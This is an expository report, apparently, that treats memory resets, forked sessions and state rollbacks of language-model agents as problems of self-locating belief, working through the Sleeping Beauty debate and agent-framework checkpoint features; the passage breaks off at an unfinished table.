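# Memory resets, forked sessions and state rollbacks of AI agents as problems of self-locating belief

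## Self-locating belief and the parts of an AI agent

In this report, an AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. The model reads and writes text. The software carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or sending a message, and returns the results as more text. Operators restart, copy and restore agents much as they do other programs. Afterwards, an agent may have no record of what it has already done, or no sign of how many copies of it are running. Philosophers have studied a similar predicament in people since at least the 1970s. They call the subject self-locating belief, meaning belief about one's own place in the world rather than about what the world is like.

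For example, an agent might be instructed to send one invoice to a named customer for a stated amount. It has drafted the invoice and is about to send it, but nothing in its context shows whether this is the first time. The software may have started the agent with the same instructions an hour ago, and that run may have sent the invoice but crashed before saving anything, causing the software to start over. The agent cannot check, because its mail tool can send mail but cannot search sent mail.

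Whether the software crashes today is a question about what the world is like, and the answer is the same for anyone who asks at any time. The agent can also ask whether it is now in the run before the crash or the run after it. That question is about where in the world the agent is, and the facts about the crash do not settle it. Suppose the operator adds a line to the instructions saying that the software crashes exactly once today, just after the first run sends the invoice, and that it then restarts the agent with these same instructions. The agent now knows the whole course of the day up to the restart, but it still cannot tell whether the invoice has gone out, because both runs read that line and the right answer differs between them.

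The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the difference with a map of the world, which a person may have drawn correctly without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. The entry also retells John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but does not learn that he is the man in the biography or that he is on the sixth floor. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which he is. Similarly, an agent may read a complete list of running sessions, two of them working on the same task, and be unable to identify its own entry unless its own text includes a session number or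 starting time to match against the list.

A *run* is one execution of the agent from a given starting state. A *history* is one complete way things may go, including every run in it. A *point* is one run at one moment. *Credence* is degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An agent can have a credence in a history (there is a crash today) and a self-locating credence, which is its credence that it is at a particular point (this is the run after the crash). Being sure of the history is enough to be sure of the point if the history contains only one point at which the agent could have its present information, but it may not be enough if the history contains two or more such points.

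### Sleeping Beauty and the copied sleeper

The standard puzzle about such cases comes from Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put a person to sleep for two days. During that time they wake her briefly either once or twice, depending on the toss of a fair coin: once on Heads, twice on Tails. After each waking they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget that waking. When she is first awakened, to what degree ought she to believe that the coin landed Heads? (The word "first" fixes which waking the question is about. She herself cannot tell that it is the first.)

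One answer is 1/2. The argument for it is that she was certain all along that she would wake, so she has learned nothing new about a fair coin. Elga defends the other answer, 1/3. The simplest argument for it is that if the experiment were repeated many times, only about a third of all wakings would follow Heads.

Elga places the first waking on Monday and the second, if there is one, on Tuesday. That leaves the sleeper with three possibilities: Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, and Tails and Tuesday. The two Tails possibilities share the same world and differ only in her position in time. In the terms above, there are two histories and three points. Elga calls the finer possibilities centered worlds, a term he takes from Lewis for possible worlds that each have a designated individual and a designated time. A point and the history that contains it together specify the same kind of possibility.

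Elga specifies in a footnote that the drug resets the sleeper's beliefs to what they were just before the researchers put her to sleep. No such drug is known, but restarting an agent from its original instructions does the same to the agent. Elga adds that the puzzle does not need the drug, so long as the sleeper believes that the set-up is as described. The billing agent would therefore need similar beliefs about its own set-up to be in Beauty's position. Beauty knows the schedule of wakings and knows that the coin is fair, but the agent may not know how often the software crashes, and its instructions may not even mention that restarts happen. In that case it is uncertain about the history itself, as well as about which point in that history it is at.

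Elga credits the problem's name to Robert Stalnaker, who first learned of examples of this kind from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff's published paper, *One Self* (1990), describes a game in a vast hotel with a drugged sleeper in each of countless rooms, but does not include the case of one sleeper who wakes repeatedly. In the hard version of the game, the organisers toss a coin 75 times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a pattern fixed in advance; in the easy version, they wake everybody. On Zuboff's view, a sleeper who wakes without knowing which version the organisers played should infer that it was almost certainly the easy one. An outsider whom the organisers lead to the room of somebody already awake cannot infer this, because the organisers would have found such a room in either version. The sleeper and the outsider can therefore draw different conclusions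 from the same waking, because they came to observe it in different ways.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) already contains a problem with the structure of Sleeping Beauty, though it doesn't involve sleep. In its Example 5, chance moves left or right. After left, the decision maker has one occasion to act; after right, he has two, provided that he continues at the first. He cannot tell the three occasions apart, so game theorists say that they lie in one *information set*, meaning that he knows he has reached some member of the set but not which. (Piccione and Rubinstein also use the word "history", but for any sequence of moves up to a given stage, finished or not.) Piccione and Rubinstein work out two candidate sets of beliefs for a decision maker who always continues: 1/3 for each occasion, or 1/2 for the occasion after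 left and 1/4 for each of the two after right. They say they have no firm view about which is correct.

A later variant replaces the second waking with a copy. The researchers wake the original sleeper on Monday however the coin lands, then let her go. If it lands Heads, they do nothing more. If it lands Tails, they create a perfect duplicate of her, with the memories she had when she went to sleep, and wake the duplicate on Tuesday. Nobody forgets anything, but whoever wakes cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy, so the three possibilities have the same structure as before.

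| Coin | Elga's version | Duplication version | The invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Monday, the only waking | Monday, the original | No crash; not yet sent |
| Tails | Monday, first of two wakings | Monday, the original | Crash to come; not yet sent |
| Tails | Tuesday, same sleeper | Tuesday, the copy | Run after the crash; already sent |

Memory erasure and duplication still differ formally. Piccione and Rubinstein use *absentmindedness* only for a decision maker who cannot distinguish two occasions on the same path. Elga's sleeper fits this definition because on Tails she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday. If the original and the duplicate count as two people, neither goes through both wakings, so neither is absentminded. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference should affect credence in Heads.

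It is unclear whether the run after the crash is the same agent with its memory lost or a second agent built to the same design. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, considers a system whose designers erase its memory as it begins to represent a new user, and remarks that one may conceive of the result as several agents. Describing the case in terms of runs and points leaves this question open, because it matters only that there are two runs with the same information.

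The table's invoice column uses a crash probability of 1/2, chosen for comparison. The agent's credence that the invoice has already been sent is then 1/3 on the first of Piccione and Rubinstein's assignments and 1/4 on the second. Both figures hold only if any earlier run, reading the same instructions, sent the invoice. If the agent is disposed to hold back on every run to avoid sending a duplicate, no run sends the invoice and the customer never gets a bill.

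### What the agent has to go on

The language model at the centre of an agent is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which are set during training and do not change while the agent works. At each step, the model also receives the *context*, which is text containing the instructions, the messages so far, the results of the agent's commands and the model's own earlier output. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and calls the model again. Only the context carries over from one call to the next. (Software often keeps intermediate results to save time, but these are computed from the weights and the context and add no information.) For an agent of this kind, the context is the only record of the session, so the agent forgets any line that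 drops out of it.

The *agent state* is everything the agent can draw on at a given moment, chiefly its weights and context. The *world state* is everything outside the agent that its actions can change, such as files, accounts and sent messages. The *harness* is the software that calls the model, runs its tools and stores, copies or restores the agent state. A file of the agent's own notes is part of the world state until the harness or one of the agent's commands loads its text into the context. In the invoice case, the crash erased the first run's context, which was part of the agent state, but not the sent message, which was part of the world state.

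Two runs of the same model with the same context therefore have the same information. The probability of the next output *a* is a function p(*a* | *c*, *w*) of the context *c* and the weights *w*, with no term for which run this is. Wherever the context is the same word for word, the model computes the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The two runs may still do different things, because the harness makes a new random draw each time. Piccione and Rubinstein treat random choice under absentmindedness in the same way, as a device that the decision maker sets off independently on every visit to the information set. But the draw does not depend on whether a run came first or second. An instruction such as "send the invoice if you are the first run, otherwise stop" does not help either, unless something in the context shows the agent which run it is in.

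A date and time might show an agent that an earlier run has taken place. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, which analyses the puzzle in Halpern and Tuttle's formal model of knowledge and probability, traces the difficulty more to asynchrony (roughly, the sleeper's lack of a clock) than to imperfect recall. A language model has no clock of its own, so it has the time only if the harness writes it into the context. Even then, the agent needs some information about the schedule to infer from "10:40" that there was an earlier run.

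Piccione and Rubinstein assume that their decision maker cannot use any external device to keep track of what he would otherwise forget. This assumption is natural for people in an experiment, but for software it is usually a design choice. Conitzer observes that it is generally impossible, or morally wrong, to make human players of a game forget specific information, whereas the designers of an AI system can specify almost anything, from a system that immediately forgets everything to one that instantly shares all its data among all its parts. He wrote this before agents built on language models came into use, but it applies equally to them. Common operations such as restarting without memory, copying into parallel sessions, sampling several continuations and restoring an earlier state can each leave an agent at one of several points that it cannot tell apart. In each case, the harness could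 have put a distinguishing mark in the context.

Here, an agent's beliefs are the probabilities it reports or acts on. An operator can ask the agent for a probability or infer one from its behavior. Suppose a duplicate invoice costs the firm 40 dollars and a missing one costs 60. If an agent that weighs only those costs sends the invoice, it is acting on a credence below 0.6 that the invoice has already gone out. This inference is harder when several runs make the same choice, because one disposition then settles several outcomes together. The reported and inferred probabilities can also differ. For example, an agent that writes "one in three" may act as though the chance were much smaller.

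The problem can arise even if the agent isn't conscious, although Zuboff's reasoning about the hotel belongs to a theory about the subject of experience. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an interpretation, which they credit to Isbell in 1957, in which the forgetful decision maker is an organisation. Many agents with the same interests act at different times on simple common instructions, and the organisation "forgets" because they communicate badly. For example, a billing office can send the same invoice twice if its clerks all work from one memo and leave no notes for each other.

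## Four operations on a running agent: reset, fork, resample and rollback

Software products use "restart", "branch" and "rewind" in different senses, so the definitions below are based on what the harness does to the agent state and to the world state. While an agent works without interruption, these two states match, because the context describes what the agent has done and the world contains the effects.

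In a *memory reset*, the harness starts a new run without the record of earlier runs in its context, while the world state persists. The billing agent that restarts after a crash with only its original instructions has gone through a memory reset.

In a *fork*, the harness copies one agent state and two or more runs continue from it. Their contexts are identical at first and can diverge afterward. The runs may share one set of files, or each may get its own copy.

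*Resampling* also starts several continuations from one agent state, but the harness keeps only some of them. For example, a programmer might have a model write five versions of a function, then test them all and keep one that passes.

In a *rollback*, the harness restores the agent state, the world state or both from a checkpoint, which is a copy saved earlier.

Many harnesses also keep an *outside log*, a record of the agent's activity that enters the model's context only if the harness loads it. The log is part of the world state, but it has its own column in the table because harnesses often leave it unchanged when they restore everything else. It may therefore show how many runs there have been even when the agent cannot tell.

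| Operation | Agent state | World state | Outside log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory reset | Discarded; a new run begins from the starting context | Left alone | Left alone, but not loaded |
| Fork | Copied; every copy continues | Left alone and shared, or copied for each run | Often copied, then continued separately |
| Resampling | Copied; only some continuations kept | Left alone, or copied for each continuation with only the chosen copy kept | May or may not keep the rejected continuations |
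| Rollback | Restored or left alone | Restored or left alone | Usually left alone |
| Resuming a session | Restored as last saved | Left alone | Left alone, then extended |
| Summarising a context | Partly discarded, with a summary in its place | Left alone | May keep the full text |

The name of an operation depends on what happens to the other runs, not on the command the operator types. When the harness loads an old agent state, the operation is a fork if the newer run continues and a rollback if the newer run stops for good. A memory reset has the same effect as rolling back only the agent state to the beginning, but it needs no checkpoint because losing the context is enough.

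Agents that search for a solution often combine several of these operations. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes agents that open an interactive tool, try a change, look at the result and then proceed, backtrack or clone themselves into parallel alternatives. Backtracking is a rollback and cloning is a fork, which becomes resampling if the harness later keeps only the best clone. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) presents a file system built for this kind of resampling. Each branch works on its own version of the files, and the system can keep the changes from only one branch. Discarding a branch removes its file changes but doesn't undo anything it sent over the network.

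### Resuming a session and summarising a context

Resuming a session gives the agent back the record that a memory reset takes away. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, a session is the conversation history that accumulates while the agent works, including every tool call and result. The kit has three options for returning to a session. *Continue* picks up the most recent session in the current directory, and *resume* picks up a session that the application specifies by ID. Both add to the existing history. *Fork* creates a new session that starts with a copy of the history and leaves the original unchanged.

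If an application uses none of these options, its agent starts with an empty history. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic describing the difficulty for long projects: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

An agent can keep its memory through a crash if the record survives. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores the session log outside the harness. When a harness fails, a new one can fetch the log and resume from the last event. However, the log may not include the last thing that happened before the crash. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) present an agent runtime that also recovers conversations from a log. They note that acting on the world and recording the result are separate operations, and a crash can happen between them. The recovered agent may then know that it requested an action but not whether the action took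 place.

Harnesses that save less often lose more of an agent's state in a crash. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, runs an agent as a graph of steps and saves checkpoints as it goes. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, developers can choose from modes ranging from the safest, which writes each checkpoint before the next step starts, to the fastest, which writes nothing until the execution ends. In the fastest mode, a crash partway through leaves no intermediate state to recover. Restarting from the previous save is then a rollback of the agent state alone by the definitions above, though the operator may think of it as resuming. LangChain also warns that checkpoints held only in working memory disappear when the process restarts. If they were the only record, the next run begins after a memory reset.

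Summarising, which developers often call *compaction*, replaces earlier messages with a shorter account so that the same run can continue within its context limit. Anthropic contrasts it with a *context reset*, in which the harness clears the context and starts a fresh agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic used context resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled. It dropped them with Claude Opus 4.5, in which that tendency was largely gone.

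A fresh agent with a good handoff note can tell that somebody has already worked on the task and how far they got. Sleeping Beauty has no such note, so she cannot tell whether she has woken before. An agent with a summary can also tell that it is partway through a job, although the summary may omit something important, such as the fact that a message has already been sent. Such an omission leaves a gap in the agent's memory, but it does not by itself create a second point at which the agent has the same information.

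### What agent frameworks copy and restore

Anthropic's documentation illustrates forking with an agent that has analysed a program's login code. The application forks the session to explore one login method, while the original session continues with another. Anthropic warns that the fork branches the conversation history but not the filesystem. If the forked agent edits a file, the edit is visible to any other session in the same directory. The agent in the original session could therefore open a file and find changes that nothing in its context explains. The fork gets its own session ID, but the kit returns that ID to the application, which need not show it to the model.

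Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a rollback command called /rewind. The user picks an earlier prompt and chooses whether to restore the conversation, the code or both. Anthropic points users to a separate branch command if they want to try another approach and keep the original session intact. Restoring the code undoes only the edits that Claude Code made with its file-editing tools, so a folder it deleted with a shell command stays deleted. Rewinding also leaves in place most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) and normally keeps changes made by people or other sessions.

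In LangGraph, the user can pick a checkpoint and either *replay* from it or *fork* from it with an edited state. LangChain explains that the steps before the checkpoint do not run again, because LangGraph has saved their results. The steps after it do run again, including calls to the model and to outside services, and may return different results. A replay therefore restores the agent's state but not the outside world. The earlier execution stays on record, so LangChain describes every resumption of a past execution as a new fork in the history. A fork in the history means that two runs are working at once only if the application also continues the old branch. If the user edits the state before forking, the agent's context may describe events that no run went through.

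Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can restore a session to its state before a chosen request. If a user makes requests A, B and C and then rewinds to before B, ADK undoes the changes that B and C made to the session. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* says that ADK keeps the undone requests in the log for debugging and auditing but does not send them to the model, so that the model "effectively forgets" them. The rewind does not restore data that ADK stores for the user or for the whole application, and developers must restore any external systems themselves.

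This can leave an agent with a trace of something it has otherwise forgotten. Suppose request B led the agent to save a note in the user's data that the user has moved to Leeds. After the rewind, the agent may read the note and not know where it came from. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for an agent's long-term memory. Its addition to ADK takes a snapshot of the whole memory at every write and can restore any snapshot, so later reads behave as though the intervening updates had never happened. It does not try to undo effects on other services.

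Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined twelve checkpoint systems and sorted them by the main thing each one restores:

| What a checkpoint restores | Systems | What it generally leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's own record: conversation, task progress, pending steps | LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex Workflows, Google ADK, Microsoft Agent Framework | Project files and running programs |
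| The workspace, mostly project files | Hermes, Cline, Gemini CLI, Claude Code | Running programs and files elsewhere on the machine |
| The whole machine or sandbox: files, memory and running programs | E2B, CRAB, DeltaBox | Services outside the sandbox |

None of these checkpoints covers the outside world, which for Wu and colleagues includes mailboxes, payment systems and remote databases. Their categories also leave out some differences between products. Cline, like Claude Code, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes restores the files from whichever checkpoint the user selects, but removes only the most recent turn of the conversation. After a rollback of several turns, its agent could still remember edits that are no longer in the files. E2B can start any number of new sandboxes from one snapshot, so the same saved state can be used for a rollback or a fork.

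In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to extend rollback to remote services. For each supported change, their system records a *compensating action*, an operation that reverses it. For instance, it saves the old values before overwriting a database row. They compared it with nine earlier systems and found that none fully coordinated local and remote state, although two did so in part. The developers made this comparison themselves, but it fits with what Wu and colleagues found. Compensation works only where a suitable reverse operation exists, as when an agent deletes a calendar entry it created. No such operation exists for a message that a customer has already read.

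### The rollback grid

Suppose a harness saves a checkpoint of an agent's conversation and files at 10:00. At 10:20 the agent deletes a test file that it considers obsolete, and at 10:30 the operator orders a rollback. The rollback can restore the conversation, the files, both or neither, and these four options match those in Claude Code's rewind menu.

| | World state restored to 10:00 | World state left at 10:30 |
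|---|---|---|
| Agent state restored to 10:00 | The agent remembers nothing after 10:00, and the file is back ("restore code and conversation") | The agent remembers nothing after 10:00, but the file is gone ("restore conversation") |
| Agent state left at 10:30 | The agent remembers deleting the file, but the file is back ("restore code") | The agent remembers deleting the file, and it is gone ("never mind") |

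When the harness restores both the agent's state and the world's, the agent considers the file again with the same information as before, and its memory is consistent with the world. When the harness restores only the agent's state, the agent may find the file missing and conclude that a colleague removed it or that it never existed.

Restoring only the world state produces the opposite error. File checkpointing in Anthropic's Agent SDK, for example, rewinds files on disk but leaves the conversation history intact. As Guo and colleagues observe, the history of tool calls may then describe effects that no longer exist. This can mislead the agent, but discarding the history would also discard evidence about what failed. The Planarian system keeps the history and adds a description of the restored environment and of how earlier attempts turned out. In a Mario platform game, an agent that used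 Planarian to retry from saved states scored 15 times as much as one without state management. The result doesn't separate the effect of telling the agent about its earlier attempts from the effect of letting it try again.

A single rollback can fall into more than one cell. According to Wu and colleagues, an agent resumes from a mixture of the checkpoint's version of whatever the checkpoint covers, some other version of the remaining internal parts, and the outside world as it is now. If the agent had also emailed a colleague at 10:25 that the file was gone, restoring both code and conversation would bring back the file but not unsend the email. The agent's memory would then match the files but not the colleague's inbox.

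Only the cases in the top row of the grid return the agent to an earlier state. In the bottom row, the agent's context still runs to 10:30, so it cannot mistake its position for its position at 10:00. If the file has been restored without its knowledge, the agent is wrong about the world but not about its place in the sequence of runs.

### Three tests for a self-location problem

Restarting or copying an agent doesn't always leave it with a question about its own place that is worth asking. The cases that matter here pass all three of these tests:

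1. There are two or more points that the agent cannot tell apart, because its weights and context are the same at each of them.
2. The number or order of these points is uncertain, or it matters to the outcome. If Beauty woke twice whichever way the coin landed, she still could not tell Monday from Tuesday. But counting wakings would no longer affect her credence in Heads, which would be 1/2 on either side of the dispute. The order could still matter, for example if she had to take a pill on Monday only.
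3. Some decision depends on which point the agent is at. Two copies of an agent that both receive the question "What is 17 times 23?" should give the same answer, so neither has any use for knowing which copy it is.

Suppose a person asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph, reads the result and asks for a warmer tone. The context grows with every message, so no two turns of the conversation have the same context. If somebody else opened a chat with exactly the same paragraph and request, the model couldn't tell the two chats apart at that point. But the number and order of such chats wouldn't matter, because each person gets a separate reply and the same reply is best for both.

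Suppose a warehouse runs an agent every night to reorder packing labels. The harness gives it the same instructions each time, plus that night's stock list, and saves nothing until the job is finished. If the job stops early, the harness restarts it from the beginning with the same text. The supplier's web form accepts orders but does not list past ones, and the stock list changes only when a delivery arrives. The agent is about to order 50 boxes of labels, and nobody is awake to answer questions.

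The agent's context is word for word the same on a first attempt and on a retry. The agent doesn't know whether an earlier attempt failed tonight, so it doesn't know how many such points there are. Whether it places the order also matters, because the warehouse needs only one delivery. It should place the order on a first attempt. On a retry, it should place the order if the earlier attempt stopped before placing it, but not if the connection dropped just afterwards. This case passes all three tests.

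A small change in the harness would make it fail. Google's *Resume stopped agents* says that ADK logs the results of completed tool calls and, after an interruption, re-runs the tool request that had not finished. It warns that tools may therefore run more than once and advises developers to add a duplicate check to tools that make purchases. If the warehouse used this feature and the connection dropped while the order was going through, the harness would repeat the request without the model deciding again. The warehouse might still end up with 100 boxes, but the agent's beliefs about which attempt it was on would not have affected the second order.

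## Rules for dividing credence among runs an agent cannot tell apart

An agent may know the probability of every possible history and still need a rule for dividing its credence among the points in those histories. Let P(*h*) be the probability of a history *h* before the agent considers its possible location in *h*. Let *n*(*h*) be the number of points in *h* at which the agent would have exactly the information it has now.

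The *thirder rule* gives each of these points the probability of its history, then rescales everything so that the total is 1:

credence in one point of *h* = P(*h*) ÷ [the sum of P(*h*′) × *n*(*h*′) over all histories *h*′]

The *halfer rule* drops any history that contains no such point, rescales the probabilities of the others, and divides each history's share equally among its points:

credence in one point of *h* = P(*h*) ÷ [the sum of P(*h*′) over all histories with at least one such point] ÷ *n*(*h*)

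In Sleeping Beauty, Heads and Tails each have probability 1/2, with one waking under Heads and two under Tails. The sum in the thirder rule is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2, so each of the three wakings gets 1/2 ÷ 3/2 = 1/3. The halfer rule gives 1/2 to the Heads waking and 1/4 to each Tails waking. Piccione and Rubinstein declined to choose between these two assignments.

*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* states both rules for systems of this kind and proves that they agree exactly when every possible history contains the same number of points where the agent might be. If a harness always runs a task three times, both rules give each run a credence of 1/3. In Halpern and Tuttle's original version of the halfer rule, the points within a history get no individual probabilities, because the problem gives no way to divide the history's probability among them. Beauty would have credence 1/2 in Tails but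 no particular credence in "Tails, and it is Monday".

### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga derives his answer by comparing the three wakings in pairs, starting with the two Tails wakings. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she would know which history she was in and be unsure only of her place in it. The two wakings feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world are true at both, so Elga concludes that she should give them equal credence. He calls this a highly restricted principle of indifference because it covers only indistinguishable points within a single history. It doesn't tell anyone to treat two rival theories as equally likely just because there is no evidence favoring either.

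Elga then compares the two Monday wakings. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday whatever happens, so they could toss the coin on Monday night, and Elga holds that the timing should not affect her credence on waking. If they do toss it then, and tell her beforehand that it is Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. By the ordinary rule for updating credences, this was also her credence a moment earlier in Heads given that it was Monday. So "Heads and Monday" and "Tails and Monday" were equally likely for her. All three wakings are therefore equally likely, and her credence in Heads on waking should be 1/3.

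Indifference matters less here than it might seem to. As *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* points out, once waking on Monday with Heads and waking on Monday with Tails get equal credence, Heads can keep 1/2 only if Tuesday gets none. In *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, Titelbaum (2008) uses no indifference principle and reaches the weaker conclusion that Beauty's credence in Heads should be below 1/2. On Sunday night, and again on Monday night after the researchers have told her the day, Beauty knows what day it is and has the same information about the coin, so her credence in Heads should be the same both times. On Monday morning she also has to allow that it might be Tuesday, when Heads would be impossible, so her credence in Heads must be lower then.

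Elga's argument implies that Beauty gives Heads 1/2 on Sunday while being certain that she will give it 1/3 on Monday. In between, she learns nothing that rules out any history, and she forgets nothing, because the researchers give her the drug only after the Monday waking. This conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires roughly that a person who knows what she will rationally believe tomorrow should believe it today. Elga accepts the conflict and offers the case as a new kind of counterexample to the principle. He explains that what day it is doesn't affect her credence in Heads on Sunday, but it does when she wakes. Her credence is then a weighted average of 1/2 (if it is Monday) and 0 (if it is Tuesday), and since she gives Monday 2/3, the result is 1/3.

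An operator who assigns probability 1/2 to a crash and an agent inside the job who assigns it 2/3 can agree about how the software behaves, because only the agent has to allow for being in the second run.

### Lewis's argument for 1/2 and its cost

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 with an argument that, as Titelbaum sets it out, has three premises. First, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 on Sunday. Second, the only evidence she gains by waking is that it is now Monday or Tuesday. Third, only relevant new evidence should change a credence, and this evidence is irrelevant to the outcome of the toss. Her credence should therefore stay at 1/2. Titelbaum observes that Lewis never explains why the evidence is irrelevant. Lewis's defenders usually answer that Beauty was certain all along that she would wake in the researchers' room, so she can learn only about her own position from finding herself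 there.

The problem arises when she learns that it is Monday. Before that, she gave 1/2 to "Heads and Monday" and 1/4 to "Tails and Monday". With Tuesday ruled out, her credence in Heads becomes 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. If the toss is due on Monday night, she should think that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed is twice as likely to land Heads as Tails. The billing agent would be in the same position if, after the first run, its harness used a random number generator to decide whether to restart it. When the agent read "this is the first run", it would lower its credence in a restart from 1/2 to 1/3, although the generator had not yet produced a number.

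Lewis accepted the 2/3. Under his Principal Principle, a person who knows the chance of an event should normally match her credence to it. But the principle has an exception for people with evidence about how the event turns out, and Lewis counted the news that it is Monday as such evidence. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, reports that nearly all later authors have found this unsatisfactory. It is hard to see how "today is Monday" could carry information about a toss that hasn't happened.

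Lewis's account also undermines the most natural reason for accepting it, which Titelbaum calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. Under this thesis, someone who learns only where she is in the world should never change her credence about what the world is like. But on Lewis's account, Beauty raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

### The double-halfer position

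*Double-halfers* give heads a credence of 1/2 both when Beauty wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. This respects the Relevance-Limiting Thesis and avoids the odd prediction about the coin. The halfer rule gives this result if Beauty reapplies it whenever her information changes. Once she knows that it is Monday, each history contains one point she might be at, so each keeps its 1/2. Lewis's Beauty instead applies the rule once, on waking, and then updates by ordinary conditionalization.

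Double-halfers therefore have to explain why learning something can differ from conditioning on it. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* models a case in which the researchers only sometimes tell Beauty the day. By the halfer rule, when they tell her that it is Monday, her credence in Heads is 1/2. When they do not, her credence in Heads conditional on its being Monday is 2/3. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a similar gap by pointing out that Beauty learns both that it is Monday and that someone has told her so. Titelbaum replies that this makes no difference if she knows from the start that the researchers will announce the day at every waking. She then learns from the second fact only that the time for the announcement has passed.

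Barlow turns the dispute into a small set of equations. Let *a* be Beauty's credence on waking in "Heads and Monday" and *b* her credence in "Tails and Monday", which leaves 1 − *a* − *b* for Tuesday. He considers three principles, each of which gives one equation:

| Principle | What it requires of Beauty | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Given Tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely | *a* + 2*b* = 1 |
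| Equivalent information | If she learns that it is Monday, she agrees about the coin with an outsider who knows only that she is awake on Monday | *a* = *b* |
| Principal Principle | On waking, she keeps the coin's chance as her credence in Heads | *a* = 1/2 |

Indifference and equivalent information together give the thirder's answer, 1/3 for each waking. Indifference and the Principal Principle give Lewis's 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Equivalent information and the Principal Principle give 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so Beauty wakes up certain that it is Monday. Barlow knows of one author who accepts this result. Most double-halfers want to give Tuesday some credence, and some also want to keep indifference. Neither is possible with ordinary probabilities if the other two principles hold, so these philosophers have to change the definition of conditional probability. Barlow proves that the three principles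 conflict in every problem of this kind unless all histories that contain any wakings or copies contain the same number of them.

Choosing between Elga and Lewis then means choosing between the principle of equivalent information and the Principal Principle. Barlow defends the former with an example in which an outsider decides in advance to call Beauty's room on Monday, and she answers. Once they have told each other everything they know, nothing would explain why they still gave the coin different probabilities. For experiments that run day by day, Barlow also shows that the principle of equivalent information is equivalent, under mild conditions, to requiring that an observer who knows the day give future random events their ordinary chances.

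Barlow's form of the Principal Principle is less secure than its name suggests, because it requires Beauty to use the coin's chance as her credence while she is still unsure of the day, and the two sides disagree about whether she should.

### Counting wakings and counting tosses

Thirders also appeal to the long-run frequency of Heads wakings. Over 100 weeks of the experiment, Beauty would wake about 50 times after Heads and about 100 times after Tails. Halfers accept the arithmetic but reply that Beauty is asked about the toss rather than the waking, and about half of the tosses would land Heads.

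*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* explains why this argument from frequencies usually settles such questions but not this one. For someone who always knows the time, the proportion of trials in which a coin lands Heads equals the proportion of occasions on which she is in a Heads trial. For Beauty, the first proportion is 1/2 and the second is 1/3, which are the two competing answers. Barlow sees the remaining difficulty as finding a precise mathematical link between either proportion and what Beauty should believe on a particular waking. Bets do not provide that link, because the best odds depend on whether the bet pays out at every waking or once per experiment.

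An operator who checks whether an agent's stated probabilities are accurate has to make the same choice. Suppose half of all jobs crash once and restart, and during each run the agent reports the probability that its job never crashes. If the operator scores every run separately, the agent does best by reporting 1/3. If the operator averages the scores within each job, so that every job counts once, the agent does best by reporting 1/2.

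### Random detail in the agent's context

Neal (2006) argues in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that Beauty does learn something by waking, contrary to the halfer's strongest point. In practice, no two wakings are exactly alike. A fly on the wall may crawl upwards on Monday and downwards on Tuesday, and her heart rate will differ slightly. Neal conditions on every detail of one's experience and memory, but only as the fact that somebody in the world has exactly these experiences. On Sunday Beauty did not know that anybody would have them.

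Let ε be the tiny probability that a given waking has exactly the details she now notices. The probability that at least one waking has these details is ε if the coin landed Heads, since she wakes once, and almost exactly 2ε if it landed Tails, since she wakes twice. The details are therefore twice as likely on Tails, and ordinary updating lowers her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Neal's argument reaches the thirder's answer without any rule for weighting points.

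Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty is a tidier version. A friend on the research team secretly rolls a die. If the result is odd, he puts a red paper where Beauty will see it on Monday and replaces it with a blue one on Tuesday. If it is even, he reverses the order. If she wakes and sees red, she can describe today as "the day of the red paper", which picks out one day without her having to know which it is. She was certain to be awake on that day if the coin landed Tails, but had only a 1/2 chance of being awake if it landed Heads. So her credence in Heads should be 1/3. Blue paper would have led to the same credence, and it is hard to see how a random color could be evidence about the coin toss. If it isn't, her credence in Heads should have been 1/3 before she looked.

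This argument depends on how much detail there is. Suppose each waking independently has probability *p* of showing the detail Beauty actually sees. The probability that some waking shows it is *p* on Heads and 1 − (1 − *p*)² = *p*(2 − *p*) on Tails. Conditioning on some waking showing it gives Heads a credence of 1/(3 − *p*). In the table, Heads stands for a history with one run and Tails for a history with two.

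| What varies in the agent's context | Probability *p* of the value it reads | Credence in Heads |
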